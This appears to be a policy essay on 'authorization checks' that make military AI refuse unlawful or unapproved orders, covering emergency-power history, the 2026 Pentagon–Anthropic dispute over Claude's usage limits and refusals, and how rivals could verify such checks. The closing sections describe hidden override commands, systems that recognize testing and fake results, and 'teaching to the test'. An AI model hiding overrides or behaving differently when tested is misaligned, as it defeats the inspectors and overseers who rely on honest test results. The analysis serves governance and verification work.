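Leaders cannot cause natural disasters, so emergencies declared over them offer a partial test of whether emergency powers themselves weaken democracy. *The abuse of emergency provisions*, by Peltz, examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. It found that democratic decline was associated with emergencies declared over domestic man-made events, but not with those declared over natural disasters. This suggests that emergency powers do little damage by themselves. Either leaders who want to weaken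 democracy choose which man-made events to treat as emergencies, or an enemy gives them an excuse that a natural disaster does not.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, a law review essay, also cautions that claims about terrorism causing democratic decline lack a robust body of theory or evidence. It tentatively suggests that emergency powers are a less likely route to decline than the growth of the state's security apparatus and terrorism's effect on democratic politics. Weeks (2014), in *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion*, expects threats to change citizens' views about freedom and order mainly in non-democracies, where leaders have more room to exaggerate.

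Authorization checks should be hard to suspend in an emergency, whether emergencies tempt honest leaders into abuse or give dishonest leaders a pretext for it. A state designing these checks therefore doesn't need to settle which way the causation runs.

### Steel in 1952 and wiretaps after 2001

On April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, whose workers were about to strike. Truman said a stoppage would endanger the troops. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents such a power and decided against it. The companies sued at once, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the seizure was illegal. Truman returned the mills the same day.

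Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952) comes close to answering the objection that rival states will field fully obedient AI. Jackson was alarmed that a president might expand his power at home by sending forces to a conflict abroad. He also raised the suspicion that emergency powers would "tend to kindle emergencies". He accepted that Congress could grant such powers by law, but objected to a president taking them for himself.

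Respecting the check led to a 53-day strike, and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett complained that no enemy could have done so much damage to production. But the United States did not lose the war because of the strike.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretapped people in the United States for intelligence purposes. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without a court order. The law already let the government start wiretapping immediately in an emergency if it applied to the court within 24 hours, which Congress extended to 72 hours that December. Officials argued that this was still too slow because the attorney general first had to determine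 that the case met the legal standard.

Bush renewed his authorization about every 45 days, each time after intelligence officials wrote a new assessment of the terrorist threat. The executive therefore decided for itself whether the danger still justified the exception. The White House briefed a few members of Congress, who could not discuss it with their staff. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of those briefed, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he could not properly evaluate the programme under these restrictions.

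The most effective resistance came from inside the executive branch. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that the programme was legal. Bush renewed it anyway, but agreed to change part of it when Comey and other senior officials prepared to resign. After *The New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005, a federal judge ruled against it. An appeals court threw out the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had listened to them. In 2008 Congress authorized a broad form of the surveillance and barred lawsuits against the telephone companies that had cooperated. It set an expiry date for the new powers, then renewed them in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

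The two cases ended differently partly because the whole country knew about the steel seizure, and the owners had good lawyers and an undeniable injury, while the people whose calls the agency intercepted didn't know they had anything to complain about.

Removing an authorization check from AI would be more like the wiretaps. An engineer could do it in secret, and a citizen could hardly sue over the missing check before the AI had acted against him. Fully obedient AI would also lack the safeguard that worked best in 2004, an official like Comey who could threaten to resign. A check is therefore much safer if nobody can remove it without the legislature and the courts finding out.

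### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, a private company, resisted the Pentagon. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

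The Pentagon argued that a private vendor should not decide how the military uses a tool it has bought. It also worried that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would violate its terms of use.

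Anthropic considered both uses unsafe and argued that the government was punishing it for saying so publicly. The government did far more than find another supplier. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the supply chain designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

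Hegseth had relied on two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under the first law was "illegal and baseless". She found that Anthropic's public criticism had been a substantial reason for the designation, and that the department's risk assessment was based on a basic misunderstanding of how the technology works.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions about Anthropic's motives. It held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, so the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Steptoe adds that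 the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved legal ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Such deference makes claiming a threat very useful to an executive.

The majority accepted fairly thin evidence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Anthropic had also resolved the refusals the court cited. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as requiring malicious intent.

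On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would give the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In the latest reported step, the government urged the court on November 18 to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

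Two days after the government's filing, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two prohibitions described in the court's opinion. The same article says the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. That use weakens the claim that Claude was too unreliable for military work, although an army may have to keep using a tool it distrusts until it has a replacement.

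The government gave Anthropic a supply chain label that it had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the 2018 law to deal with hostile foreign actors. A state can therefore use a power it created for foreign enemies against a domestic company. Each side could also claim to be making the country stronger. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials told the court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's global lead in AI. The Pentagon based its case more on what Claude might refuse to do than on the capabilities of a rival's AI.

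Neither of Anthropic's limits was an authorization check, but the appeals court's reasoning could apply to such checks. If a company trained its model to refuse domestic orders that lacked a legislature's approval, the Pentagon could call that refusal an operational risk too, even if the company had good intentions. A check that Congress required would be much safer, because the Pentagon could hardly call compliance with a statute a product defect.

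### Supplier clauses and waivers

Memorandum 11, issued three months after the designation, would make it harder for any supplier to resist government demands. According to Crowell & Moring, it requires contract clauses to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. The clause guards against suppliers in the same terms as adversaries. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

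Part of this is reasonable. A company that could switch off a country's drones would have unelected power over that country's defence, and a foreign spy inside the company might gain the same power. But the memorandum removes the supplier's veto without giving one to anyone else outside the executive. Its wording would still allow a court or legislature to hold a veto, because neither is a commercial entity or an adversary.

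At the Department of Homeland Security, an executive official can waive some limits on the use of AI. The department handles border and immigration enforcement, so its AI is often used on people inside the country. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that a revised version of the department's Directive 139-08 lets its chief AI officer waive "any requirement of this Directive and implementing policy, including prohibited uses". The directive still forbids officials to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches or the denial of benefits, but the chief AI officer can waive that rule where only the directive imposes it.

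To grant the waiver, the officer must consult other officials, consider the circumstances and write down the technical and operational reasons. The officer cannot waive a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy. These rules are sensible for an exception needed quickly, such as using an unapproved system after a hurricane. But the conditions MeriTalk lists do not require an emergency, the consent of a court or Congress, or publication of the reasons. An authorization check with a waiver like this would do very little to stop a department's leadership, although it would stop junior officials.

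### Designs that resist erosion

A state could protect authorization checks by requiring a second branch of government to consent before anyone changes them, by giving every exception an expiry date, or by publishing each suspension. Here is how each would work if the republic's president asked to suspend the domestic-use check after an attack on an air base:

| Design | If the emergency is real | If the president is planning a coup |
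|---|---|---|
| A second branch must consent | Help may come too late if its members cannot meet | He has to persuade, replace or bypass them |
| The exception expires | The AI may lose its powers before the danger is over | He has until the expiry date, which may be long enough |
| A public log records the suspension | There is no delay, but the enemy can read it too | People have a warning, but nothing stops him |

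Requiring a second branch's consent protects best against a coup, and constitutions often require it for emergencies. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, which analyses 351 constitutions, reports that in 2017, 56% of those with emergency provisions required someone other than the declarer to approve an emergency, up from 44% in 1950. However, the second approval sometimes comes only from the cabinet, which offers little protection against a president who appoints it. Some leaders have also escaped legislative oversight by dissolving the legislature, and only 15% of emergency provisions forbid this. The AI should therefore treat a dissolved legislature's silence as a refusal.

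For software, the consent could take the form of a second digital signature, without which the drones would reject any change to the check. But an army also has to make urgent repairs. If an enemy finds a trick that makes drones misread foreign missions as domestic, engineers may need to fix it the same night. A state can reduce this problem by keeping the check in a small program separate from the AI model. Engineers could then repair navigation or targeting on the ministry's signature alone, and would need the second signature only to change the check. A duty judge could sign at night, with several deputies in different cities in case of an attack. This works if the program only checks that an authorization has the right form. If the AI model judges whether there is an insurrection, any retraining might change its judgment, so the second branch would have to test the new version before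 approving it.

Expiry dates are meant to stop exceptions from outlasting the threat. In the Roman Republic, emergency powers ended automatically after six months. By 2017, about 36% of the constitutions surveyed set a time limit and required the legislature to approve extensions, up from just under 19% in 1979. But an expiry date achieves little if the executive can renew the power on its own, as Bush did with the wiretaps. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979. According to Temple University, presidents have come to renew emergencies routinely, with limited constraint from Congress and deference from judges.

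Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar, proposed a stricter version in 2004, in which the legislature has to approve each extension by a larger majority than the last. After about six months, four-fifths of the members would have to agree, so a little over a fifth could end the emergency. This rule would suit permission to use AI against the population, but it would be dangerous for permission to fight an invader, because a small faction could disarm the country during a war. AI makes expiry dates easier to enforce, since drones can stop using a power when it expires without an official having to give it up, though their clocks would need protection from tampering.

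A public log causes almost no delay, and it would have made the wiretaps much harder to hide. But an enemy can also use it to learn when and where a state has changed its defences. The republic could immediately publish that someone had suspended the check, under which rule and until when. It could give the location and the evidence only to a court and a legislative committee. The committee would need its own technical staff and the right to act on what it learned, neither of which Rockefeller had.

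These designs still depend on people who are willing to use them. Peltz finds that abuse is less likely where a country has an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate, and that the wording of the emergency provisions also matters. But van Lit, who matched 50 episodes of democratic decline with similar countries that did not decline, found no single formal institution that prevents it. A state would do better to combine several safeguards than to rely on one.

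Making the rules too strict can also lead a government to avoid them. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world*, studied 48 mostly autocratic states from 1970 to 2014 and found that governments declared emergencies more often where doing so was politically easy. That supports making suspension difficult, but a government blocked from the formal route may take another. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, India's president issued so many orders through quasi-emergency mechanisms that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. An authorization check should therefore apply to any order to use AI against the population, whether or not the government has declared an emergency.

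The wiretapping law of 1978 offers a useful model for the hours before a judge or legislator can respond. The AI could act at once on the president's order, and stop if the second branch had not approved within a day. Like any exception that rests on the president's word alone, this one could not cover parliament, the courts or the election commission. It would also have to exclude lethal force against people, because a judge can't undo it afterward. Human soldiers or police would handle any lethal force that could not wait. In the meantime, the republic could still use its drones to search for saboteurs or guard a power station.

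## What a state signals by adopting checks alone

A state that protects its authorization checks at home may also hope that the checks will make rivals less afraid of it. In the earlier invented example, a rival who saw weakness raised the yearly risk of war from 2% to 3%. If the rival felt reassured instead, and the risk fell to 1.5%, the state's yearly chance of fighting and losing a war would fall from 0.8% to about 0.7%, even though its army fought worse.

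### Cheap declarations and costly signals

A rival learns very little when a state announces that its AI will never attack without lawful approval. The announcement is easy to make, and a government planning a surprise attack would make it too. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by doing it.

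Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, describes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by creating audience costs, meaning that voters or politicians at home would punish them later if they did not follow through. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilizing troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. He notes that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not hold in every real case.

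Leaders in a crisis usually want to show that they will fight. A state that adopts authorization checks wants to show that it will hold back, which can be harder. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine an extreme version of this problem, in which powerful AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage: it could get its way on everything and keep that position indefinitely. They are not sure that such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared one might start a war to prevent it. They adapt four kinds of cost from the political scientist Kai Quek. The examples in this table apply them to authorization checks:

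| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its commitment | The president promises publicly that AI will not attack first without a vote |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The state pays to develop and test the check |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The state pays every year for a court to supervise the check |
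| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its commitment | The state keeps some of its AI chips in a neutral country, which can seize them if it attacks first |

Sunk costs and installment costs are poor signals of restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would lose 10 in a preventive war. An aggressive state would gain 20 by attacking later, once it was stronger, while a restrained state would gain nothing. The restrained state would give up as much as 10 now to avoid the preventive war, and the aggressive state would give up as much as 30, because it would also keep its chance to gain 20. Since the aggressive state would accept any cost that the restrained state would, the rival learns nothing from seeing either accept it.

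Now suppose that the state ties its hands, so that breaking its promise would reduce its payoff by 25. Even an aggressive state would do better to keep the promise, because attacking would bring 20 − 25 = −5. Both kinds of state make and keep the promise, so the rival still can't tell which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know. This is commitment, which changes what a state will do, rather than signalling, which reveals what it already wants. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating the two mechanisms, which scholars had often confused.

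Governments may be reluctant to bind themselves. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that because states want to be able to stay out of the wrong war, they rarely tie their hands and prefer sunk costs. Sunk costs, however, are of little use for showing restraint. Reiter's main reason applies to commitments to fight, not to a war-initiation check, which leaves a state free to stay out of any war and restricts only its freedom to start one. A president who values the freedom to attack without asking anyone may still refuse such a check.

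### New power and new leaders

Even a promise that binds a state today may not bind it later. One reason is what Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, in which a state's incentives change once it becomes much stronger. For example, a penalty of 25 would no longer deter a state if new weapons raised its gain from attacking to 200. Sums that seem enormous now might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and a state that dominated the others might not care about its reputation. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States.

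Their other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change with its leaders, or as the same leaders get used to power. In their model, the rival refrains from a preventive war only if the chance of such a change is no greater than what the rival would lose in that war divided by what it would lose if the state later attacked. If it would lose 10 in the war and 100 in the later attack, it will tolerate a 10% chance. Suppose each change of leader brings a 4% chance that a restrained state becomes aggressive. Over three changes the chance rises to 11.5%, so a rival that looked that far ahead would fight now, even if it fully trusted the present government.

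A rival usually has more doubts than this. It may not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the other state will get one, or whether that state would use it. Patell and Guest think a modest increase in its confidence might then prevent war. Authorization checks also apply to more ordinary military rivalry, where a state gains less by breaking its word, so a smaller penalty might deter it.

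### Specifications, procedures and war powers

Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, since they expect any single one to be inadequate. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers define how a model should behave. This would have some value as a signal even if officials could easily get around it, but they doubt it could become a guarantee. Training does not always produce the behaviour developers intend, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can undo some of that training with little effort. The government might also have other models that the rival does not know about. Making the behaviour permanent would create a different danger, because nobody could correct a mistake or remove a badly chosen principle.

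Patell and Guest also propose internal procedures under which agencies would limit access to any model whose guarantees had been removed, audit each removal, and change the specification only through a public process. They expect these procedures to constrain the government only slightly. They also don't expect spending on research into making models follow their specifications to impress a rival much, because developers and governments want reliable models anyway. The same is true of spending on testing authorization checks.

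Patell and Guest's proposal on war powers is closest to a war-initiation check. Congress would require the president to consult it before using force against a foreign state, so that a president who launched a first strike against Congress's will would face a higher audience cost. They use "first strike" to mean an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. They warn that the wording matters. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. A first strike by drones might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in hours. Covert action leaves another gap, because the president can restrict notice to a few congressional leaders and sometimes delay it. Patell and Guest suggest replacing the current requirement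 of notice "in a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline.

Some of these measures could alarm the rival they are meant to reassure. The rival might take an update to Directive 3000.09 as a sign that the United States had learned of new AI capabilities, or stricter oversight of secret weapons programmes as a sign that new weapons were coming.

### What a rival can infer from each scope

A war-initiation check offers the most reassurance to a rival that fears a surprise attack, because a vote in the legislature would give that rival some warning. Adopting the check can signal restraint because it would greatly hinder a state that plans such an attack but barely affect one that does not. It also constrains a president more than a duty to consult does, because the drones would not move if the president ignored the legislature.

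AI that checks authorization before starting a war resembles what Patell and Guest call active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. They cite the precedent of permissive action links, the locks that prevent people from firing nuclear weapons without authorization. These locks constrain individuals but not the military as a whole. A check on starting wars would have to constrain the commander in chief too.

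The rival has to believe that the check is real, which is a problem of inspection, and that it covers enough of the state's forces. A state that left its crewed bombers and missiles outside the check could still attack without warning. The president might also try to deceive the AI by claiming that the rival had attacked first, just as the operator of an active shield might try to deceive the shield. Patell and Guest think a geographical limit would be harder to fool, because the weapon only has to establish its location. For example, drones could stop at a line on the map until the legislature voted.

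A rival learns almost nothing directly about a state's foreign intentions from a domestic-use check, since the state's drones will sink the rival's ships as readily as before. The check may still help indirectly by protecting the domestic audience that can impose audience costs. If a president could use drones to silence parliament and the press, nobody could punish him for breaking a promise to the rival.

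The same check may also make a change of intentions less likely. In the example above, each change of leader brought a 4% chance of aggression. Suppose a quarter of this chance comes from leaders who first seize power at home, and the check stops them all. The chance falls to 3% for each change and to 8.7% over three, below the 10% that the rival will tolerate. The effect could easily be smaller. Elected leaders start wars too, and a ruler who answers to no legislature may not regard another country's legislature as a safeguard.

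A conduct check is little evidence of whether a state will start a war, because an aggressor can fight within the law of war. It could give enemy soldiers more reason to expect drones to accept their surrender, which may matter once a war has begun. The battlefield disadvantage of a conduct check is closest to an installment cost, since the state bears it in every war, whoever started it.

### Protection without a signal

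A domestic-use check barely weakens a state abroad, which is the best argument for adopting it alone but also makes it a poor signal to a rival. A government that meant to conquer its neighbours could adopt the check and lose hardly any foreign missions, so the rival could not tell that government from a peaceful one. The state could apply the check to foreign missions as well, but it would then give up fighting power to prove that it is peaceful, and the rival might still not believe it.

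The tension is smaller than it looks, because a state that keeps its promise loses nothing by binding itself. A signal only has to hinder a state with other intentions. A domestic-use check is a good signal to parliament and the voters because it would hinder a president who plans a coup, while a foreign government would learn more from a war-initiation check, which would hinder a surprise attack. A state that wants to reassure both audiences probably needs both checks, but the domestic-use check is worth having for the protection it gives even if rivals ignore it.

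### Whether a rival sees weakness

A rival might conclude that a state with checks will not fight back. According to Reiter, the economist Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped the theory of deterrence, thought that a threat is most credible when carrying it out leaves little room for judgement. AI that can refuse an order seems to leave more room. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that autonomous weapons make threats more credible, because a state can use force precisely and cheaply without a large mobilization, but that they also create opportunities for unintended escalation. Threats would lose some of that added credibility if a rival expected the weapons to refuse orders.

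An AI that checks authorization would still carry out authorized retaliation. If the law lets the armed forces repel an attack at once, or the legislature has approved retaliation in advance, the AI has no reason to refuse. A check that covers only domestic use would not apply to such an order. Cold War deterrence also relied on people, who might have refused, rather than on machines that could not. Reiter finds that states do not try to make their threats credible by giving computers the power to start a war. Even the Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", did not have that power, although many people believe it did.

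A state that loses some credibility may still deter a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival would gain 10 from an attack if the state did not retaliate and lose 50 if it did. The rival should hold back whenever it thinks the chance of retaliation is above one in six. If checks lower its estimate from 95% to 85%, it is still deterred. But a threat to fight for an ally is often less credible to begin with. If checks lower the estimate from 20% to 10%, the rival may attack.

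The danger is therefore greatest for allies. A war-initiation check might hold the drones back until the legislature had voted, and by then the invasion of an ally might have succeeded. The legislature could avoid this delay by approving the defence of named allies in advance. Allies also already live with some uncertainty, since Reiter finds that every alliance since 1945 has included flexible language that lets its members stay out of a war. But they might still worry more about drones that visibly wait for a vote than about a clause in a treaty.

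Retaliation also passes the check only if the AI accepts that an attack has happened. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary might trick an active shield into registering no attack, which would leave the defences locked. Sabotage or a cyberattack might have the same effect if nobody could quickly trace it. To avoid this, the state could have its AI confirm that a designated officer has declared an attack, instead of judging the evidence itself. That would make the defence more reliable, but it would give one officer the power to start a war.

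A state may deter an enemy by threatening to destroy its cities, even though carrying out the threat would violate the law of war. A conduct check makes this threat less credible because the AI would refuse the order, no matter who had approved it in advance. A state that relied on such threats would have to keep those weapons under human command or limit its threats to lawful targets.

### Three unilateral steps and what followed

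The United States has several times restrained itself without waiting for its rivals. On November 25, 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence (*Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). He supported a British draft treaty that until then only Canada had backed, and hoped that other nations would follow. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, but dropped its opposition in 1971 and signed the resulting convention in 1972.

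The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly expanding its own biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to build a new programme based on genetic engineering to between 1969 and 1971. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a massive expansion at the time of the signing. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention.

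Zilinskas also points to the poor state of Soviet biology, whose scientists appealed to military needs to bring genetic engineering into the country. It would therefore be too simple to conclude that Moscow saw American restraint and exploited it. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that American intelligence spread false stories about a secret American programme that had continued after 1969. These stories contradicted the signal the president had sent, and Soviet officials seem to have believed them and increased their production of anthrax.

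Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was also a fairly weak signal. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which was a reason to give them up whatever other countries did. The United States kept its nuclear weapons, so the secret Soviet biological weapons programme did not leave it defenceless.

The nuclear initiatives of 1991 brought a much better response. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. No treaty required these steps, but Gorbachev had his own reasons to gather in Soviet weapons, because a failed coup in Moscow that August had raised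 fears that his government might lose control of them. The two sides never agreed on inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of breaking some of its promises.

In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris pledged that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth's surface. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own satellites and left more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution calling on all states to make the same pledge, but Russia and China voted against it. The United States gave up little, since it could still develop such missiles and its own satellites would be safer with less debris in orbit.

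| Step | Response of the main rivals | Could outsiders see a violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | The Soviet Union signed a treaty and secretly expanded its programme | Hardly, because laboratories could hide the work |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | The Soviet Union announced similar cuts, and Russia later kept some of its promises | Partly, because some withdrawals were visible but warheads are easy to store |
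| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Russia and China voted against the resolution, though many other countries supported it | Yes, because radar can track the debris |

Three cases cannot show how rivals usually respond, but they suggest that a rival's own interests matter more than another state's example. The Soviet Union reciprocated in 1991, when it also wanted tighter control of its weapons. A ruler who fears his generals might similarly want AI that checks their authority, but he has much less reason to want a check on himself. Authorization checks are also more like biological research than satellite tests, because a rival could claim to have adopted them and secretly leave them out.

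### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962 that a state should take a series of small steps instead of relying on one large one. He called this GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes his six rules for the steps:

- The state takes greater risks only as the opponent reciprocates.
- It varies the kind of step and the place.
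- The opponent cannot predict a step before the announcement.
- The state sincerely intends to reduce tension.
- It announces each step publicly beforehand and invites a response.
- It continues for a considerable time, even if the opponent does not respond immediately.

President John F. Kennedy's initiative of June 1963 followed a similar pattern. He announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers, and within ten days of the speech the two countries had agreed on a hotline. They signed a test ban that year, although it allowed underground tests. By the autumn, progress had slowed. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, blamed objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approaching American election. Moscow had also begun making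 its own proposals, so Washington could no longer control where the process led.

It is unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said later that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech and that he, Bundy, had only recently heard of GRIT. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, credits both Kennedy and Bush with using the approach. Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book that someone had sent him, as she notes, but he may not have read it.

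Bidgood also reports an objection from Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states. Nothing in GRIT ensures that an opponent who has behaved well on small matters will do so when the stakes are higher, and the temptation to cheat grows with each round. Osgood seems to have recognized this danger, because his revised 1980 criteria put much more emphasis on protecting a state whose opponent defects.

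The imaginary republic could begin with a domestic-use check, which involves almost no military risk. Next it could put a war-initiation check on its drones in one border region and invite its rival to pull back some forces there. If the rival pulled back, the republic could extend the check to other regions. Otherwise it could stop there and keep the domestic-use check, which it wants anyway. Its nuclear forces would stay outside the sequence. The republic would find it hard to follow Osgood's rule about surprise, since a legislature has to debate such steps in public. Wheeler's objection applies most strongly to the last step, because a rival might cooperate in a quiet border region to persuade the republic to put the check on its main strike force.

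## Whether a state can verify a rival's authorization checks

If a rival responded to the republic's first steps by announcing that its AI now checks authorization, the republic would find this much harder to verify than a troop withdrawal from the border, which it could check by satellite. The objection from rivals rests on the assumption that the republic could never verify such an announcement.

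The rival's announcement would contain five separate claims, any of which could be false even if the other four were true:

| What the rival must show | How it could cheat | The same question about missiles |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is in the system | It publishes a rule that its software does not enforce | A missile's size and its silo show what it is |
| The inspected system is the one in service | It shows inspectors a special version | Inspectors can look at missiles in the silos they would fly from |
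| Every copy in service has the check | It leaves the check out of some drones | Satellites can count the silos |
| No hidden override exists | A secret command makes the AI obey without checking | No secret command can turn one missile into two |
| The check stays in place after the inspection | It installs new software the next day | Building more missiles takes months or years |

Missiles were not always easy to count either. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how the Soviet Union once used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted inspectors at both missile and space sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped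 demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Drones with and without authorization checks are unlikely to become easier to distinguish in this way, because they differ only in their software.

A proposal to ban autonomous weapons ran into the same problem. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wanted to forbid weapons that decide for themselves when to fire but allow remotely controlled ones. They pointed out that a software switch might convert one into the other, and that proving the absence of such an option is "virtually impossible". In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) adds that even if inspectors read an army's software and found nothing wrong, the army could quickly upload a different version afterwards.

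A state that wants to cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to discover. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 90% chance of discovering any one of a missing rule, a special version, an unchecked drone or a later change, but only a 20% chance of discovering a hidden override. The rival will use an override, so the chance of catching it is 20%. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part. They note an exception when a state combines several violations that are each too small to attract attention.

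### Published rules and exercises

The rival could begin by publishing the law that its AI enforces. This would let outsiders look for loopholes, such as a clause allowing the ruler to approve his own orders. It would also give the rival's officials and soldiers something to appeal to. But a published law is no evidence that the software follows it.

The rival could also invite foreign observers to an exercise in which drones wait at a line on the map until the legislature has voted. European states already observe each other's manoeuvres under an agreement called the Vienna Document, and Altmann proposes similar visits to help verify a ban on autonomous weapons. The exercise would show that the rival has a working check, but not that it uses the check outside exercises.

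In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann write that inspections and national intelligence together should reveal any violation of their ban large enough to matter strategically, because an effective autonomous weapon needs extensive development and trials. This reasoning is much less reassuring for authorization checks, because a drone that ignores the check flies and shoots exactly like one that has received authorization. The rival could therefore train openly for a war it would fight without asking its legislature, and the exercises would look to observers like practice for an authorized war.

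### What a passed test is worth

Inspectors could also test the AI directly by giving it unauthorized orders and seeing whether it refuses. This is better evidence than a published rule, but hidden behaviour can survive testing. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest state might recognize when someone is testing its system and fake the results. A state that knows the questions in advance can also "teach to the test", in the words of Harack's *AI Verification* (2026), by building a system that passes but defeats the purpose of the rules. Inspectors therefore have to keep some of their tests secret.

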